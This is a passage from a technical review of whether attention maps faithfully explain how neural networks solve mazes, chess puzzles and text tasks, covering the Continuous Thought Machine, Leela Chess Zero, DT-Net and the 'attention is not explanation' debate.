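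Later work supports the finding but narrows it. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of the fifth and seventh moves in the same network, although a probe could read the seventh only poorly. It also found evidence that the network compares alternative lines of play. In puzzles with two good lines, disrupting the third move of one often made the network favour the first move of the other.

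But Cruz also sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square, and found that L12H12 mattered mainly when the opponent's reply lands on the square of the first move, as when a pawn captures the knight on g6. Such puzzles made up 47 percent of the puzzles before Jenner and colleagues filtered them, and 83 percent of the set they used. In three-move puzzles where the reply lands elsewhere, no single head had a strong effect. L12H12 was also more important in positions that lead to checkmate. Cruz concludes that he can't tell whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

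Another limit is that the network can show signs of look-ahead and still give the wrong answer. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's final output step to its earlier layers to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. In many puzzles, a middle layer gave the correct move but the full network gave a different one. They repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and found all the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects.

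In 63.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still ahead after the last attention step, but the network dropped it in the feed-forward layer that follows. An attention map can't show this change. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe moves, since most of the forgotten solutions involve sacrificing a piece. When they steered the network away from that preference, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had forgotten. So a map can correctly show a step that the network uses and still fail to predict the answer.

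### Order over time and order across layers

The networks differ in where the order of their attention appears, and in how thoroughly researchers have tested it:

| Network | Where the order appears | Order | Most direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTM on parity | from tick to tick | forward or backward, depending on the run | comparison with accuracy and certainty over time |
| Continuous chain of thought | from thought to thought | outward from the start, on several branches in parallel | attention to each type of edge |
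| Transformer on trees | from layer to layer | backward, from goal to root | swapping head outputs between trees |
| Leela Chess Zero | from layer to layer | from a later move to the first | removing a single attention weight |

The CTM and the continuous chain of thought apply the same layers many times, so their attention can move over time. The tree transformer and Leela complete the relevant steps within one pass, so their attention won't show a spot that moves over time, even if they work step by step.

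Averaging over layers would also hide the steps. In the tree example, the average of layers 2 and 3 would give half the attention to the edge 3→6 and half to 1→3. These edges form the solution path, but the averaged map would no longer show that the network traced it backward from the goal. The order in which the network writes its answer would suggest that it worked forward to the goal instead.

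## Does a traced path show a general algorithm rather than memorised answers?

In the run of 150 ticks, the CTM's attention continued past the hundredth move. Darlow and colleagues think this suggests the network has learned "a general procedure" for mazes instead of memorising its training data. Sakana AI made a stronger claim in its announcement, saying the continued movement shows the network "indeed had learned a general solution to this problem".

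Besides memorising answers or learning a general algorithm, a network can learn a rule that works on new mazes only if they resemble the training mazes. This argument omits that possibility, which is much harder to rule out than memorisation. The attention maps provide little evidence against it.

### Stored mazes, a limited rule or a general algorithm

Suppose a network fills in dead ends, but only for ten rounds. The small maze in the first section needs three. Ten rounds are enough for any loop-free maze whose dead ends are at most ten cells deep, including mazes the network has never seen, so it hasn't memorised the answers. But it fails when a dead end is 40 cells deep, which is more likely in larger mazes. If it could run for more rounds, it would have a general algorithm for loop-free mazes.

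So a network that solves mazes may have stored its training examples, learned a rule that works only near the training size, or learned a general algorithm. The CTM's results bear on these hypotheses as follows:

| Result | Stored mazes | Rule that works near the training size | General algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High accuracy on new 39×39 mazes | ruled out | fits | fits |
| Attention continues past the hundredth move | hard to explain | fits | fits |
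| Near-perfect accuracy on longer routes in 39×39 mazes | ruled out | fits | fits |
| Lower accuracy on 99×99 mazes | ruled out by the mazes it solves | fits | fits only if more ticks would help |

The accuracy on new mazes is enough to rule out the hypothesis that the network stored the training mazes. A 39×39 picture has room for 19×19 cells, and there are more than $10^{100}$ ways to join these into a maze without loops. The 5,000 test mazes are therefore very unlikely to include any of the 45,000 training mazes. Darlow and colleagues could have made this point without attention maps. To add evidence, a map would have to help decide between the other two hypotheses.

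### Attention past the hundredth move

The experiment used an ordinary 39×39 maze, and some of the training mazes also had routes longer than 100 moves. The network had therefore trained on similar images, and a rule that works only at this size would be enough to continue along the path. The curriculum may also have trained it to attend slightly beyond the moves it had already learned.

Only the running time was new to the network. Without decay, synchronisation tends to grow with the number of ticks. For example, a pair whose product averages 1 has a value of 8.7 at tick 75 and 12.2 at tick 150. Many of the numbers behind the query can therefore grow larger than they were in training, yet the attention stayed on the path. This is evidence that the network is stable over time, but it doesn't show extrapolation to larger mazes.

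It also leaves out the hardest part of solving a maze, which is choosing the right branch at each junction. On a route longer than 100 moves, the network has to produce its answer by tick 75, before the averaged attention reaches the goal. This answer is nearly always right in the tests with longer routes. So, as the lack of detours already suggested, something other than the moving spot must have picked the right branches. It may have been the heads that attend more broadly, which Darlow and colleagues also mention in the conference paper's appendix. If so, the movement past the hundredth move shows that the network can keep following a route, but it is weak evidence that the network could find one in a much larger maze.

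A team member wrote in *Question regarding Positional Information and Internal World Models in CTM* that the network would probably output a longer path if it could, and suggested giving the trained network more ticks and some further training. A stricter test would freeze the network and train only a new output matrix for moves 101 to 200. A single matrix can do little computation, so if it produced the right moves on new mazes, the network must already have computed them.

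### Moving the start

To test longer routes, Darlow and colleagues used a procedure they call re-application. They run the CTM for 75 ticks, follow the moves it outputs, move the red start pixel to the last valid position, and run the network again on the new picture. Here is the procedure on the small maze from the first section, for a network that can output only three moves at a time:

```
call 1   start at S   Right, Right, Right   ends at C
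call 2   start at C   Down, Down, Right     ends at K
call 3   start at K   Down                  ends at G
```

In each call, the network receives a maze of the usual size and has to output only the beginning of a route. For the CTM on 39×39 mazes, this is the task it was trained on. A route of 350 moves takes four calls, but the network never has to produce more than 100 moves at once. The loop that joins the calls is part of the researchers' program. (As future work, they propose a form of training in which the neurons keep their activity from one call to the next, which would make the calls more like one long computation.)

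With re-application, the CTM was nearly perfect on 39×39 mazes for routes of any length. This again rules out recall of stored mazes. It also shows that the network can start in the middle of a corridor or at a junction, such as C in the example, which has three open neighbours. That is weaker evidence of a general algorithm if the training mazes also started in such places. A rule that works only at the training size could also produce these results, because the test mazes were no larger than the training mazes.

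The procedure can also let the network recover from a mistake. Suppose that in the second call the network went right to D and then tried to go through a wall. The last valid position would be D, so the next call would start there, and the network could still get back to the correct route. When the CTM solves a maze in several calls, one of them may therefore have gone wrong. Comparing the number of calls with the minimum for the route's length would reveal such cases.

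### Larger mazes

Only the test on 99×99 mazes goes beyond the training size, with images 6.4 times as large in area. Darlow and colleagues used the same re-application procedure and found that performance "begins to taper off". They attribute this to the greater distance between start and goal. That is plausible even with re-application, because even the first move of a 1,000-move route is right only if it leads towards the branch that contains the goal. In a larger maze, the goal may be much further away and the wrong branches much longer. The CTM still solves some of these mazes, so its rule extends beyond the training size to some extent. How far it extends depends on why the accuracy falls, and distance isn't the only possible reason.

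Accuracy could fall on long routes simply because errors accumulate over more calls, even if each call works as well as it does on small mazes. If each call succeeds 98 percent of the time and the network can't recover from a failure, it completes 94 percent of routes that take three calls but only 74 percent of those that take 15.

Attention may also become more diffuse in a larger picture. A 39×39 picture gives 100 locations to attend to, and a 99×99 picture gives 625. Suppose the right location's score is 6 higher than the others, which are all equal. Its weight is then 0.80 among 100 locations but only 0.39 among 625. The same query would retrieve mostly irrelevant information in the larger picture, even though the right location still had the highest weight. Reliance on padding, discussed earlier, would cause problems there too.

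Finally, the published test stops every call at tick 75, which may be too early because a general algorithm usually needs more steps on larger mazes. Running each call for 150 or 300 ticks would show whether more time helps. If it did, that would be much stronger evidence of a general algorithm than the attention maps provide. Testing routes of fewer than 100 moves in 99×99 mazes would also be useful, because each route needs only one call, so errors could not accumulate across calls.

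### A network that jumps ahead

CTMs also learn other ways of solving mazes. In the same appendix, Darlow and colleagues describe networks under tighter constraints, such as 50 ticks for routes of 150 or 200 moves. One network jumped ahead a short way along the path, traced that section backwards, jumped forwards again, and repeated this until it solved the maze. Darlow and colleagues call the strategy "highly-performant" and include a video of it, but they don't give its accuracy.

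Lack of time probably explains the strategy. The original network covers 100 moves in 75 ticks, or about 1.3 moves per tick. Covering 200 moves in 50 ticks takes four moves per tick, which is about the width of one location on the attention grid. Following the path one location at a time would leave few or no ticks to spare.

This strategy would also be easy to misread with the rank correlation from the section on measurement. Suppose a path has 12 positions and attention visits them in chunks of four:

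```
4 3 2 1   8 7 6 5   12 11 10 9
```

Nine of the 11 steps go backwards, but the correlation between tick and position is 0.79. A researcher who looked only at the correlation would conclude that the network traces the path forwards with a few mistakes.

The appendix also describes networks that, early in training, traced the whole maze quickly and roughly, then started again more slowly. This behaviour and the backward solutions mentioned earlier mean that CTMs learn several procedures for the same task, as they did for parity.

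A heading in the original report by Darlow and colleagues says the CTM learns "the general procedure". The word "the" is misleading, because there are many general algorithms for solving mazes. A network that traces the path step by step and one that jumps ahead might both have learned one, or neither might have. Researchers would have to test each network on larger and different mazes to find out. The shape of the trace is a poor guide, because a network that jumps ahead could extrapolate better than one that traces the path neatly.

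### Networks that extrapolate without attention

The networks that extrapolate furthest beyond their training size in these studies have no attention mechanism. The recurrent networks that Schwarzschild and colleagues trained in 2021 extrapolated only to 13×13 mazes, and not reliably. In 2022, Bansal and colleagues' DT-Net, whose output closely matches dead-end filling, extrapolated to much larger mazes.

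DT-Net receives the maze again at every repetition, so the input remains available throughout a long run. Its training also prevents it from relying on a fixed schedule. The researchers run the network for a random number of repetitions without training on them, then train it to reach the solution within another random number of repetitions. It therefore has to improve whatever partial solution it has reached.

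Knutson and colleagues tested DT-Net on 100 mazes at each of ten sizes, from 9×9 to 99×99. With 3,000 repetitions, it solved every maze, including the largest, which have 121 times the area of those in training. DT-Net's task is easier than the CTM's in one respect, because DT-Net outputs a mask and can use a purely local rule. But its results show that a network can extrapolate far beyond its training sizes without producing a path-shaped attention trace.

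DT-Net isn't general either. It could solve mazes with 121 times the training area, but every maze in that size test started in a dead end, as in training. When the start could have several open neighbours, accuracy fell to 72 percent even on 9×9 mazes, and the failure rate stayed about the same as the mazes grew. Accuracy also dropped rapidly when mazes contained loops, and running the network for longer didn't help.

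PI-Net, a network of the same size that Anil and colleagues introduced in 2022, became less accurate on mazes larger than 59×59, and increasing the repetitions from 1,000 to 3,000 made no difference. But it still solved 94 percent of 9×9 mazes when the start could have several open neighbours. Which of the two networks looks more like a general algorithm therefore depends on how the researcher makes the mazes harder. Darlow and colleagues varied only route length and maze size, so their tests would miss failures like DT-Net's on loops.

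When Knutson and colleagues included even a tiny fraction of mazes with loops in the training data, networks became much better at solving such mazes. The researchers suspect that these networks had learned a different algorithm, but couldn't identify it. Surprisingly, the more varied training did not improve extrapolation.

They also found that DT-Net's internal state usually keeps alternating between two states, even after thousands of repetitions, and that this didn't affect whether the network solved the maze. A general algorithm such as breadth-first search stops when it is done, but a changing state in DT-Net doesn't mean the network is still searching.

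### Maze-Hard

Maze-Hard is a benchmark from 2025 with 1,000 training mazes and 1,000 test mazes of 30×30 cells, in which a system has to find a shortest path. In *The Lagrangian Brain*, He and Wu (2026) compare their own planner with three recurrent networks:

| System | Year | Maze-Hard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HRM (Hierarchical Reasoning Model) | 2025 | 74.5% |
| TRM (Tiny Recursive Model) | 2025 | 85.3% |
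| PTRM | 2026 | 86.73% |
| He and Wu's planner | 2026 | 100% |

The training and test mazes are the same size, so a high score shows that the networks didn't just memorise mazes, but not whether they learned a general algorithm or a more limited rule. The scores may also understate how well the networks do, because mazes can have several shortest paths. He and Wu compare the networks' scores with how often their own planner matched the one path stored as the answer. If the networks got credit only for that path, some of the answers marked wrong may be equally short routes.

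He and Wu's planner is essentially breadth-first search from the goal. A cell becomes active when a neighbour is active and then can't become active again for a while, which keeps the wave moving outward.

The planner also solved all 100 loop-free mazes at each of three larger sizes, up to 240×240 cells, or 64 times the training area, as a general algorithm would be expected to. However, He and Wu built most of the algorithm into the planner by hand. They used the training mazes only to choose the order of directions for breaking ties and to decide that the wave should start at the goal. Four directions have 24 possible orders, so with two possible starting points there were only 48 options. The result shows that the algorithm works, but it isn't evidence that a network can learn one from examples.

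He and Wu also tried a version that left out the wave and used only a rule about the 3×3 patterns in the training solutions. It found no paths. Every small part of a wrong route can look like part of a correct one, so checking local patterns isn't enough to find the correct route.

Running time also matters for a theoretical reason. Work by He and Wu shows that transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can't decide, for mazes of every size, whether two cells are connected. This holds unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same, which most computer scientists doubt. A CTM with a fixed 75 ticks presumably has the same limitation. It could have a general algorithm only if it solved larger mazes when given more ticks, which the 99×99 test didn't check.

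### Search written out in text

Language models that accept images can solve mazes accurately by writing out a search. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave models from four companies 100 pictures of mazes, most of them between 5×5 and 13×13 cells, and asked for the shortest path as a list of moves. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 96 of them, and GPT-5.4 solved 91.

The models typically turned the picture into a text grid and then worked through possible paths step by step, which Rodríguez Salgado describes as breadth-first search in prose. They went back to this strategy even when he told them not to build a grid or search it. At its medium reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 used about 2,200 tokens for each maze it solved.

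GPT-5.5 seems to depend mostly on its written search to solve the mazes. With reasoning turned off, it solved only 15, and eight of those were nearly empty grids with a straight path to the goal. This result is better evidence than the CTM's attention trace because it shows what happens to the answers when the model can't carry out the steps. The comparison is imperfect because the reasoning setting may change more than the amount of text the model writes.

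Misreading the picture is a separate source of errors. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 percent of the mazes from pictures but 90 percent when it received the correct grid as text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 6 to 80 percent. The low scores on pictures were mainly due to misreading, so they don't show that these models can't search a maze.

A written search can also run out of tokens. On ten harder 20×20 mazes, GPT-5.5 hit its token limit and solved only four. These failures may reflect only that limit, although a longer written search also leaves more room for mistakes. Breadth-first search works on mazes of any size but can still exceed a token limit when written out, so the failures don't show that the model was using a rule limited to smaller mazes.

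## Why can attention mislead as an explanation?

A network whose attention runs along the correct route may not have used that attention to find the route. Researchers who work on language have argued since 2019 about whether attention explains how a network reaches its answer. They ran their tests on small networks that process text, but the problems they found also apply to maze solvers. The Continuous Thought Machine has a further problem because it steers its attention and produces its answer from different neurons.

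### Changing the weights, keeping the answer

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks in which an LSTM reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. Attention takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into an answer, such as whether a film review is positive. Many papers had highlighted the most attended words in such texts as if those words were the reason for the answer. Jain and Wallace argued that if this is right, the attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different answers.

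They ranked the words by how sensitive the answer was to each one and compared this ranking with the ranking by attention. They used Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple layer that processes each word separately, the correlation rose to about 0.65 on both. They suspect that the LSTM causes the mismatch because each of its vectors can contain information about the whole text, so attention to the vector for "waste" may not be attention to the word itself.

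They also shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each text and left everything else unchanged. In one negative review, where the original attention highlighted "waste", shuffling changed the predicted probability by a median of only 0.006. Next they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the answer by at most 0.01. For the same review, they found a set that highlighted "was" instead and gave the same prediction. Such alternatives were common in every dataset, with the clear exception of one in which the network detected diabetes from hospital records. There, changing the attention usually changed the answer, probably because a few words were decisive.

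Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this test was too loose. The search chose new weights separately for each text, with no check on whether any trained network would produce them. An average film review has 179 words and the answer is a single number, so it isn't surprising that many sets of weights lead to the same answer. They also argued that attention is one of several possible explanations, so finding another doesn't refute it.

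They proposed four tests. In one, they retrained the network with uniform attention, which gives every word the same weight. On news articles, the F1 score hardly changed, from 0.964 to 0.960. Such data can't settle the dispute because the network barely needs attention for the task. In another test, they trained eight copies from different random starting points to see how much attention varies from that alone. It varied a lot on records without diabetes, which makes the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive.

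The remaining tests work together. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an "adversary", a complete network that imitates the original's answers while attending as differently as possible. They then gave each network's attention weights to a much simpler network, which processes every word separately and has to use the weights it receives. These are the F1 scores on two sets of hospital records and two sets of film reviews:

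| | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Retrained with uniform attention | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Adversary | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, original's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

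On three of the four datasets, the adversary does about as well as the original, but its weights are poor guides for the simple network on every dataset except anemia. The original's weights are good guides on all four, so ordinary training produces attention that marks informative words. But the simple network's results show only that the weights contain useful information about the text, not that the original network gave its answer because of those words. The adversary also works, yet its attention map would mislead anyone who read it as a list of reasons.

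The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that a prediction may have several valid explanations, and Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that their adversarial models should worry anyone looking for the one faithful explanation. Serrano and Smith (2019) took a middle position in *Is Attention Interpretable?* after changing the attention weights in trained text classifiers. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" which inputs matter but is not a fail-safe indicator. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) tried to reconcile the results by comparing tasks, and found that attention weights are informative when the model needs attention to make its prediction.

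### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about whether attention can serve as an explanation, but they now mostly test this case by case. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, separates plausible explanations, which make sense to a reader, from faithful ones, which identify what the model uses. An attention trace along a maze path is highly plausible, but the review argues that only interventions can establish whether an explanation is faithful.

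A single attention mechanism can give a faithful explanation on one kind of input but not on another. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) tested attention in systems that detect fake voices. On replayed recordings, the attention weights passed an intervention test of faithfulness, with a correlation of 0.62. On synthetic speech, the correlation was −0.28, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The attention maps were equally stable in both cases, so stability does not show that a map is faithful.

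Attention can also look nearly the same whether a model succeeds or fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied how a language model responds when told not to use a certain word. When the word was most tempting, the share of attention on it was 0.012 if the model obeyed and 0.011 if it didn't. The share on "Do not" was 0.006 either way.

Some applied work still relies on attention as an explanation, usually with a check. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which predicts the laws relevant to a court case, treats attention as partial transparency and tests it by removing the most attended sentences. *CVTA* (2026), which presents a forecasting model, makes the stronger claim that the model's attention weights are faithful, partly because removing the three least attended variables had almost no effect. That result is weak evidence, because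 removing a variable with a weight of, say, 0.01 can hardly change the average, whatever the attention means. Removing the *most* attended variables is a more informative test.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) calls the question contested and notes that most of the original experiments used networks that classify text. The numbers from those experiments therefore can't be applied to mazes, but the reasons attention can mislead still apply, and two of them follow directly from how attention works.

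### A large weight on a small value

An attention map leaves out the values, so a location with a high weight can still contribute very little. Here is an example with two cells of a maze:

| Cell | Weight | Value | Contribution | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | (0.1, 0) | (0.08, 0) | 0.08 |
| B | 0.2 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.6) | 0.60 |

The attention map would show a bright spot on A, but B contributes 7.5 times as much. A map based on the length of each contribution would give A a share of 0.12 and B a share of 0.88.

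*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured these lengths in BERT, a transformer language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Earlier studies had found that BERT gives very large weights to the marker that separates two passages. The paper found that the marker's vectors were small where its weights were large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so the weights badly overstated how much BERT took from it. A head that has nothing to look up must still put its weight somewhere, and it seems to use the marker for this. The weights were much less misleading for ordinary words, where the correlation was only −0.06 and vector lengths typically varied by about 22 percent around the average.

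Even a long vector may have little effect, because later layers may ignore the direction it points in. But correcting for length takes little computation, especially for the CTM. The picture doesn't change during the run, so each head has one fixed value per location, and a researcher could calculate all 1,600 lengths for a maze once and use them at every tick. The maps that Darlow and colleagues published show only weights.

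The correction would be most useful at the end of the trace, where attention settles on the goal. This looks like arrival, but the goal could also be a resting place for attention, like BERT's marker. Even a large value would add little new information at this point, because a head that attends only to the goal reads the same vector at every tick.

### What a position already contains

In a transformer with several layers, late layers attend to vectors in which earlier layers have already mixed information from different cells. For example, in a two-layer network that processes three cells, cell 2 might attend to cell 1 in the first layer, and cell 3 might attend to cell 2 in the second. The second layer's attention map would show cell 3 attending only to cell 2, although cell 3 may also contain information about cell 1.

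*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced two ways of tracing this. Attention rollout assumes that each position keeps part of its old content and takes the rest from wherever it attends. With the usual equal split, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) writes it, the calculation for layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I$$

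where $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$ is the table of attention weights averaged over heads, and $I$ stands for each position keeping its own content. Multiplying these tables across the layers gives the share of every input in every final position. In the example, cell 2 is half cell 1 after the first layer, so cell 3 ends up with 0.5 from itself, 0.25 from cell 2 and 0.25 from cell 1 (if it attended only to itself in the first layer).

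The other method, attention flow, treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each input to the final position. In the example, the narrowest pipe on every route to cell 3 has a capacity of 0.5, so all three cells get the same score. Rollout gives cell 3 the same score as attention flow does, but gives cells 1 and 2 only half as much, so the scores depend heavily on each method's assumptions. According to *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), a survey, both methods match sensitivity-based measures of importance better than raw attention does. But both use only the attention weights, so neither corrects for small values. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) also stresses that rollout doesn't describe exactly how a transformer's internal states change.

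The CTM has a single attention layer, so there are no attention maps from successive layers for rollout to multiply. The model mixes information before and after this layer. The convolutional layers before it give each feature vector information about its surroundings. In principle, this information can come from up to seven locations away, since about seven of the layers work on the final 10×10 grid, though such networks usually depend more on nearby locations. Attention on the path may therefore pick up information about a dead end beside it.

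The private neuron networks and synchronisation, which come after the attention step, retain information from earlier ticks. If the network takes in information about a junction at tick 5, its answer at tick 60 can still depend on it, even when the attention map at tick 60 highlights a different place.

In *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, Hannagan (2026) showed that the order of internal states has little direct effect on the answer of the CTM that Sakana AI trained to classify ImageNet photographs. He recorded these states and fed them into the output synchronisation in random order, and the final accuracy was 72 percent, the same as in the original order. This follows from the formula, because a sum without decay is the same in any order. Nearly all of the maze solver's neuron pairs also have no meaningful decay. The order of attention can still matter indirectly, because what the network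 attends to at each step influences its later states.

### The only way in

The CTM's design is also the best argument for taking its attention seriously. Once the image network has computed the maze's features, they can reach the rest of the network only through attention. The starting state is the same for every maze, so without attention every maze would get the same answer. When Hannagan cut the attention in the ImageNet network, it classified every photograph as a football helmet.

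This alone doesn't make the weights an explanation. In Jain and Wallace's text classifiers, attention was also the only route from the encoded words to the answer, yet shuffling the weights still had little effect. A plain average of the word vectors was often enough for those classifiers, but an average is almost certainly not enough to solve a maze. With uniform attention, the CTM would read the same average of 100 feature vectors at every tick and would have to recover a route of up to 100 moves from it. So it must read selectively to some degree, though not necessarily along the path.

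Hannagan's other changes to the ImageNet network separate these two questions:

| Change to the attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.3% |
| Queries from a different photograph | 67.5% |
| First query repeated at every tick | 48.0% |
| Uniform attention | 14.5% |
| No attention | 0.1% |

The network clearly needs to attend selectively and to move its attention. Uniform attention may look worse here than in the tests by Wiegreffe and Pinter partly because Hannagan didn't retrain the network. But the network does nearly as well with queries made for another photograph, because most of its attention schedule is the same for every photograph. The movement of its attention over a dog's face is therefore mostly routine, and is weak evidence of a chain of reasoning about that dog. In two small CTMs, for handwritten digits and for tiny photographs, swapping or freezing the queries made almost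 no difference.

The maze trace follows corridors that differ from maze to maze, so a shared routine is a much less likely explanation for it. The maze solver's attention is probably more informative on this point than the ImageNet network's. Interventions on attention in maze solvers, which the next section covers, can test this directly.

### Separate neurons for looking and answering

The CTM computes its query from one group of 32 neurons and its answer from another group of the same size. The answer at tick $t$ doesn't take the query or the attention weights as input. Attention can influence the answer only indirectly, through the effect of what the network has read on the activity of the answer neurons. Each tick adds only one term to each of their synchronisation sums.

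The answer has even less influence on attention than attention has on the answer, because the network never receives its answer back as input. If a researcher replaced $W_{\text{out}}$, the matrix that turns synchronisation into moves, with random numbers, the network would produce nonsense, but its attention would follow exactly the same path. Attention can therefore trace the correct path perfectly whatever answer the network gives. In a trained network, the shared recurrence links the two, and the strength of that link has to be measured.

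The separation also allows one to run ahead of the other. The answer neurons could encode the next 20 moves while the query neurons are still steering attention through the current corridor. Or attention could reach the goal while the list of moves is still wrong. (The ImageNet network is less neatly divided, because it draws its neuron pairs at random from the whole population and 98 percent of its neurons take part in the answer.)

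Path-following attention also appears in networks with different success rates. In *Continuous Memory Machines*, a CTM limited to 10 million parameters got 88.8 percent of individual moves right but solved only 37.4 percent of new mazes completely. The paper's new design solved 61.6 percent on average, and the paper reports that it preserves the CTM's path-following attention. If the smaller CTM's attention follows the path as consistently as this suggests, it often does so in mazes that the network gets wrong, though the paper doesn't report how often.

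### Does attention arrive before the answer?

If the network finds its route by attending along the path, attention should reach each part of the path before the network selects the corresponding move. Attention that arrives later can't have supplied the information for that move, and the trace would look more like the network retracing a route it had already found.

The CTM outputs a complete list of moves at every tick, so this is straightforward to measure. For move $m$, let $\hat{y}_m^t$ be the network's choice at tick $t$, and let $T$ be the last tick. The choice is settled at the earliest tick after which it never changes:

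$$t_{\text{out}}(m) = \min\{\,t : \hat{y}_m^s = \hat{y}_m^T \ \text{for all } s \ge t\,\}$$

Let $t_{\text{att}}(m)$ be the first tick at which attention reaches the place where the move starts, for example when that location's weight first exceeds 0.2. The lag is $t_{\text{out}}(m) - t_{\text{att}}(m)$. In the lettered maze from the first section, the fourth move is Down, from C. Suppose the fourth entry in the list is Right, Down, Right, Right, Down over ticks 1 to 5 and then stays at Down, while attention first reaches C at tick 8. The lag is 5 − 8 = −3, meaning the move settled three ticks before attention reached C.

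A few precautions would make the result more reliable:

- There are only five kinds of move, so some entries will be right early by luck. Turns and junctions are better test cases than straight corridors, where repeating the previous move is a good guess.
- One location covers about four pixels, and attention covers about 1.3 moves per tick, so lags of up to three ticks mean little.
- The heads need separate treatment. If one of them scouts ahead, the average map would make attention seem late.
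- Synchronisation accumulates slowly, so the network may have worked out a move some ticks before its output shows it. A probe on the neurons' current activations could detect the move earlier.

A positive lag, where attention reaches a move before the answer settles on it, wouldn't prove that attention supplied the move. Both could advance at the same pace from the start of the path, as the curriculum encourages. Comparing the same move number across mazes would help. If attention reaches the start of move 40 at tick 28 in one maze and at tick 36 in another, the move should also settle later in the second maze if it depends on what attention reads there. A small negative lag is also ambiguous, because the feature vectors let the network read some way ahead. Reading ahead would be a hard way to explain moves that settle when attention is still 30 or 40 moves away.

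Nobody appears to have published this measurement for mazes. Darlow and colleagues plotted the predicted route and the attention together at several ticks, which is the kind of data it needs, but they didn't calculate when each predicted move stopped changing. Their parity results come closer, because in one network the certainty about each position rose as attention reached it.

Hannagan's measurements on ImageNet are the closest thing to a timing test in a CTM. By tick 8, the network had reached its final choice for 82 percent of the photographs, but its attention kept moving until tick 50. Much of the information was available even before the first reading. With 50 categories, a probe identified the right one 75 percent of the time from the average of the image features, and 79 percent from the neurons' state at tick 1. However, a photograph needs only one label, while a maze needs up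 to 100 moves in the right order, so the maze solver may well depend on later readings in a way that the classifier doesn't.

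## Does changing the attention change the solution?

Changing the attention changes the solution in at least one maze solver. When Shen and colleagues forced part of their network's attention to spread evenly over the grid, the share of 30×30 mazes it solved fell from 71 percent to almost zero. But this network's attention does not trace a path through the maze. It differs from step to step mainly in how local it is, so the experiments show how much the network depends on reading nearby cells, not whether attending along the path helps the network find it.

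### One transformer, two states

The network of Shen and colleagues keeps two vectors for every cell of the grid, $z_L$ and $z_H$, and updates them in turn:

$$\text{L-update: } z_L \leftarrow f(z_L + z_H + x), \qquad \text{H-update: } z_H \leftarrow f(z_H + z_L)$$

Here $x$ is the encoded puzzle and $f$ is a transformer with four layers and eight heads per layer. Both updates use $f$ with the same parameters, and the only built-in difference is that L-updates take $x$ as input. One cycle consists of the updates L, L, H, L, L, H, and the network runs for up to 16 cycles. It reads its answer from $z_H$.

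Shen and colleagues trained separate copies of the model on mazes and on Sudoku, where each row, column and 3×3 box of a 9×9 grid must contain the digits 1 to 9 once. After every update, they applied the output layer to both states, $z_H$ and $z_L$. The output from $z_H$ was always a complete answer, though sometimes a wrong one, while the output from $z_L$ left some cells undecided, and these cells changed from one update to the next. $z_L$ was never trained to produce readable answers, so its output is only a rough guide to what it contains.

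The difference between the states nearly vanished when both updates received the puzzle. Sudoku accuracy also fell, from about 59 to 51 percent. Adding a token that marked which state was being updated brought it back to 58 percent, so the network seems to benefit from being able to tell the updates apart. Maze accuracy fell only from 73 to 70 percent, and just one of 12 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

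### Extra attention to mistakes

In Sudoku, each cell has 20 peers, the cells that share its row, column or box. In the last layer, when a cell had no rule violation among its peers, about 0.76 of its attention went to them in L-updates and 0.52 in H-updates. Uniform attention would put 20/81, or about 0.25, on the peers, so attention in H-updates was spread more widely than in L-updates but was still concentrated on peers. For cells with a violation among their peers, the difference between the two kinds of update was only 0.04. Attention was also more local in L-updates on mazes, as described in the section on measurement.

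L-updates also gave wrong cells more attention, which may help repair mistakes or may only reflect greater attention to neighbours in general. For maze cells next to an error, the wrong neighbours received 0.081 more attention in L-updates than in H-updates in the last layer. Direct neighbours in that layer, right or wrong, each received 0.041 more on average, so two wrong neighbours would get about 0.082 more even if attention didn't favour mistakes.

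To separate the two explanations, Shen and colleagues made the equal-distance comparison mentioned earlier, between wrong cells and other cells in the same neighbourhood:

$$\text{extra} = (L - H)_{\text{wrong cells}} - (L - H)_{\text{other cells}}$$

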